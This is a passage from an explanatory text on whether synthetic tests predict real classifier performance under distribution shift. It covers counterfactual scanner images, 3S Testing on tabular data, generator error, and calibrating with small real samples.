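On IDC, blur came marginally closer than the counterfactual images to the size of the real change, even though it missed the improvement. On the Lorad scanner, all five fixed alterations came closer than the counterfactual images. These alterations barely changed the classifiers' performance on mammograms, so their small errors on the Lorad suggest that the real fall there was small too. By the same reasoning, the real fall on the 2000D was probably about 0.04, so the counterfactual images, with an error of 0.031, reproduced only a small part of it.

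### How far the Imperial College result extends

For X-ray scanners, the correlation is 0.93 but the rank correlation (τ) is only 0.49, probably because of how the team pooled the results. The 18 pairs consist of nine classifiers tested on Philips images and nine tested on IDC images. If performance fell for all nine on Philips and rose for all nine on IDC, in both the counterfactual and the real test, then every comparison between a Philips result and an IDC result comes out in the right order. These make up 9 × 9 = 81 of the 153 possible comparisons. A test that predicted only the direction of the change, and ordered the classifiers at random within each scanner, would therefore have an expected τ of 81/153, or 0.53, slightly above the reported value. On this reading, the study provides good evidence that counterfactual images predict whether a scanner change will hurt performance, but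 none from X-ray scanners that they predict which classifier will do best on a given scanner.

Stammel and colleagues report no significance tests because, as they acknowledge, the pooled results aren't independent. Many share an architecture, a training procedure and test images. Testing eighteen classifiers also provides less evidence than testing eighteen scanner changes would. The X-ray result is based on one pair of manufacturers, and the mammogram result on three target scanners.

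The generator also had an advantage over the fixed alterations because it was trained on unlabelled images from the target scanners, though none were of the test patients. A fairer comparison would use the same images to choose settings for the alterations, for instance by adjusting contrast and sharpness until the altered X-rays matched the target scanner's on average.

Stammel and colleagues used each fixed alteration at a single strength for every shift, such as a contrast factor of 1.7. If the real scanners differ in opposite directions, the same alteration can hardly predict a fall in performance on one and a gain on another. A contrast factor below 1 might have suited one of them. The classifiers had also trained on images with varied colours and blur, so some of these changes were familiar. Stammel and colleagues say that suitable strengths are hard to choose and that other alterations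 are possible beyond the five they tested. Their results show that a generator given information about the target predicts better than alterations chosen without it. This finding is useful to a hospital that has unlabelled images from its new scanner, but it doesn't show that fixed alterations would still do worse if a tester tuned them.

### Simulating another population

A new population can lower a model's accuracy even if every measurement is perfect. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, simulate such changes in tables with a method called 3S Testing. It has four steps:

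1. Train a generative model on the real test data. They use CTGAN, an adversarial network designed for tables.
2. Choose a new distribution for one or more columns, for instance a higher average age.
3. Draw values for those columns and let the generator fill in the others, including the correct answer.
4. Run the model under test on the generated rows.

If c stands for the chosen columns, the simulated population has the distribution

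pˢ(X) = pˢ(X_c) · p(X_rest | X_c).

Only the first factor changes, so the method assumes that 70-year-olds in the new population resemble those in the old one in every other respect.

A tester could also reweight the real data by rejection sampling, which keeps each real row with probability pˢ(x_c) / (M · p(x_c)), where M is the largest ratio of the two densities. This needs no generator but relies on very few rows when the shift is large. If 20 of 2,000 people in the test data are over 75, and the new population has 30% in that age group, those 20 people determine 30% of the score. If the model is right about 80% of them, the standard error for the group is 8.9 points, which alone adds 2.7 points of uncertainty to the total.

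Van Breugel and colleagues shifted single columns across their whole range in five datasets and compared three estimates of the model's accuracy with the true value. The table gives the mean error in percentage points.

| Dataset | 3S Testing | Real data with a shifted mean | Real data, rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Support (patients) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
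| Bank | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Drug | 5.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| SEER (US prostate cancer) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

The advantage is large except on SEER, where simply shifting the mean was more accurate for large downward shifts (2.6 points against 5.5). However, the researchers produced the "true" values by rejection sampling from a much larger set of real data, not from populations that had really shifted. The assumption that only the chosen column's distribution changes was therefore true by construction, and the experiment shows how well the generator works when that assumption holds.

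A second experiment used a real difference between countries. The researchers trained models on American prostate-cancer patients to predict who would die, then estimated the models' accuracy on British patients using only the British distributions of up to four columns, such as age and tumour stage. The estimates from 3S Testing were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 for unadjusted American data and 18.0 for reweighted data. Three methods that had full British records without outcomes were off by 20 to 25 points. 3S Testing was less accurate with only one column, because British and American patients of the same age still differed in other ways.

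This is strong evidence for one pair of countries, but it doesn't account for differences in death rates. The researchers balanced both datasets so that half the patients in each had died, although 94% of patients in the original American data survived. The model's actual accuracy at a British hospital would also depend on that hospital's death rate.

### When the generator is wrong

In most of the tests described so far, the tester knew the correct answers or copied them from real inputs, but the generator in 3S Testing produces the answers itself. A good model will appear to make mistakes if the generator blurs the relation between a tumour's stage and survival, and a mediocre one will appear accurate if the generator makes that relation too regular.

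van Breugel and colleagues measured this by estimating a model's accuracy for five racial groups in the census data with three kinds of generator. The second column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the generated and real tables that is 0 if they have the same distribution. The others give the error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for groups that make up the stated share of the data.

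| Generator | Distance | 86% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.03 | 0.3 | 17.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Normalising flow | 0.09 | 16.3 | 26.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 26.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.51 | 25.9 | 35.4 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |

A seemingly small rise in distance, from 0.03 to 0.09, made most of the estimates worthless. Even CTGAN, the best of the three, was wrong by almost 18 points for the second-largest group. A single distance for the whole table doesn't reveal such errors.

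To estimate the generator's uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues train several copies from different random starting points, run the test with each and report the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. In groups with fewer than ten real rows, these intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, which they treat as a sign that the tester should collect more data. The intervals reflect errors that vary between copies, but they miss any error that all the copies share, which can happen because the copies have the same design and learned from the same rows.

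### Calibrating with a small real sample

A few real results can correct some faults of a synthetic test. For example, the carmaker in the first table could measure only models A and D in real fog, then fit a straight line to predict the real changes from the synthetic ones.

| Test | Line through A and D | Prediction for B (real: −8) | Prediction for C (real: −12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | real = 4 × synthetic | −8 | −12 |
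| Test 2 | real = −4 × synthetic − 48 | −12 | 0 |
| Test 3 | real = synthetic − 10 | −8 | −12 |

Calibration corrects the error in size in Test 1 and the error in direction in Test 3. Test 2 started with the smallest error, but nothing can correct it because its results contain no usable information about which models fall further. Real data never fit a line perfectly, so a tester needs more than two models and should leave some out of the fit to check its predictions.

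A real sample can also show which synthetic strength matches real conditions. In the earlier example of two classifiers with the same average, the one whose accuracy collapsed scored 88% at fog level 3 and 55% at level 4, while the steadier one scored 73% and 68%. If the first classifies 71.5% of real foggy photographs correctly, those photographs match level 3.5, and the second should score about 70.5% on them. If the second scores 55% instead, the photographs must contain some difficulty that the fog program doesn't imitate. Sometimes no synthetic strength matches. For example, a ResNet-50 did worse on OOD-CV's real bad weather than on generated weather of any strength.

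For a single model, the tester can combine both results and give each a weight that reflects its likely error. Suppose the synthetic test gives 74%, and past comparisons suggest that it is typically off by five points. The model gets 66 of 100 real photographs right, with a standard error of 4.7 points. If the two errors are independent, each result should have a weight proportional to one over its squared error:

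w_real = (1/4.7²) / (1/4.7² + 1/5²) = 0.53.

The combined estimate is 0.53 × 66 + 0.47 × 74 = 69.8%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. With 1,000 real photographs, the real result's weight would rise to 0.92, so the synthetic test would barely affect the estimate.

Van Breugel and colleagues have a simpler version, 3S+, which adds the real rows to the synthetic ones and scores the model on all of them. They report almost consistent benefits, but the weight of the real data in the score depends on its share of the rows. In the census experiment, the method generated about 1,800 rows for every group, matching the size of the largest group in the real test data. A group with 1% of the 2,100 real rows would have about 20 real rows and 1,800 synthetic ones, far too few real rows to offset the generator's bias.

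The real sample needs correct answers and has to be representative. A hundred photographs from one foggy morning are good evidence of how a model handles that morning's conditions, but not necessarily of how it handles fog in general.

### Without a real sample

Without labelled inputs from the new conditions, the tester can't calibrate the size of the fall, and a correction from a similar case may not apply. In the mammogram experiment, the same generator and classifiers had an error of 0.003 on one new scanner and 0.031 on another. A hospital that had checked the method on the first scanner would have no reason to expect a tenfold larger error on the second.

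Unlabelled real images help to some extent, since a generator can learn a new scanner's appearance from them and a tester can compare its output with them. But how realistic synthetic images look is different from how well they predict performance on real ones. Agnihotri and colleagues observe that ImageNet-C's snow looks unlike real snow to a person, yet results on it had the highest correlation with real results of any weather they tested. They needed labelled photographs of streets in real snow and fog to discover this and the failure of synthetic fog.
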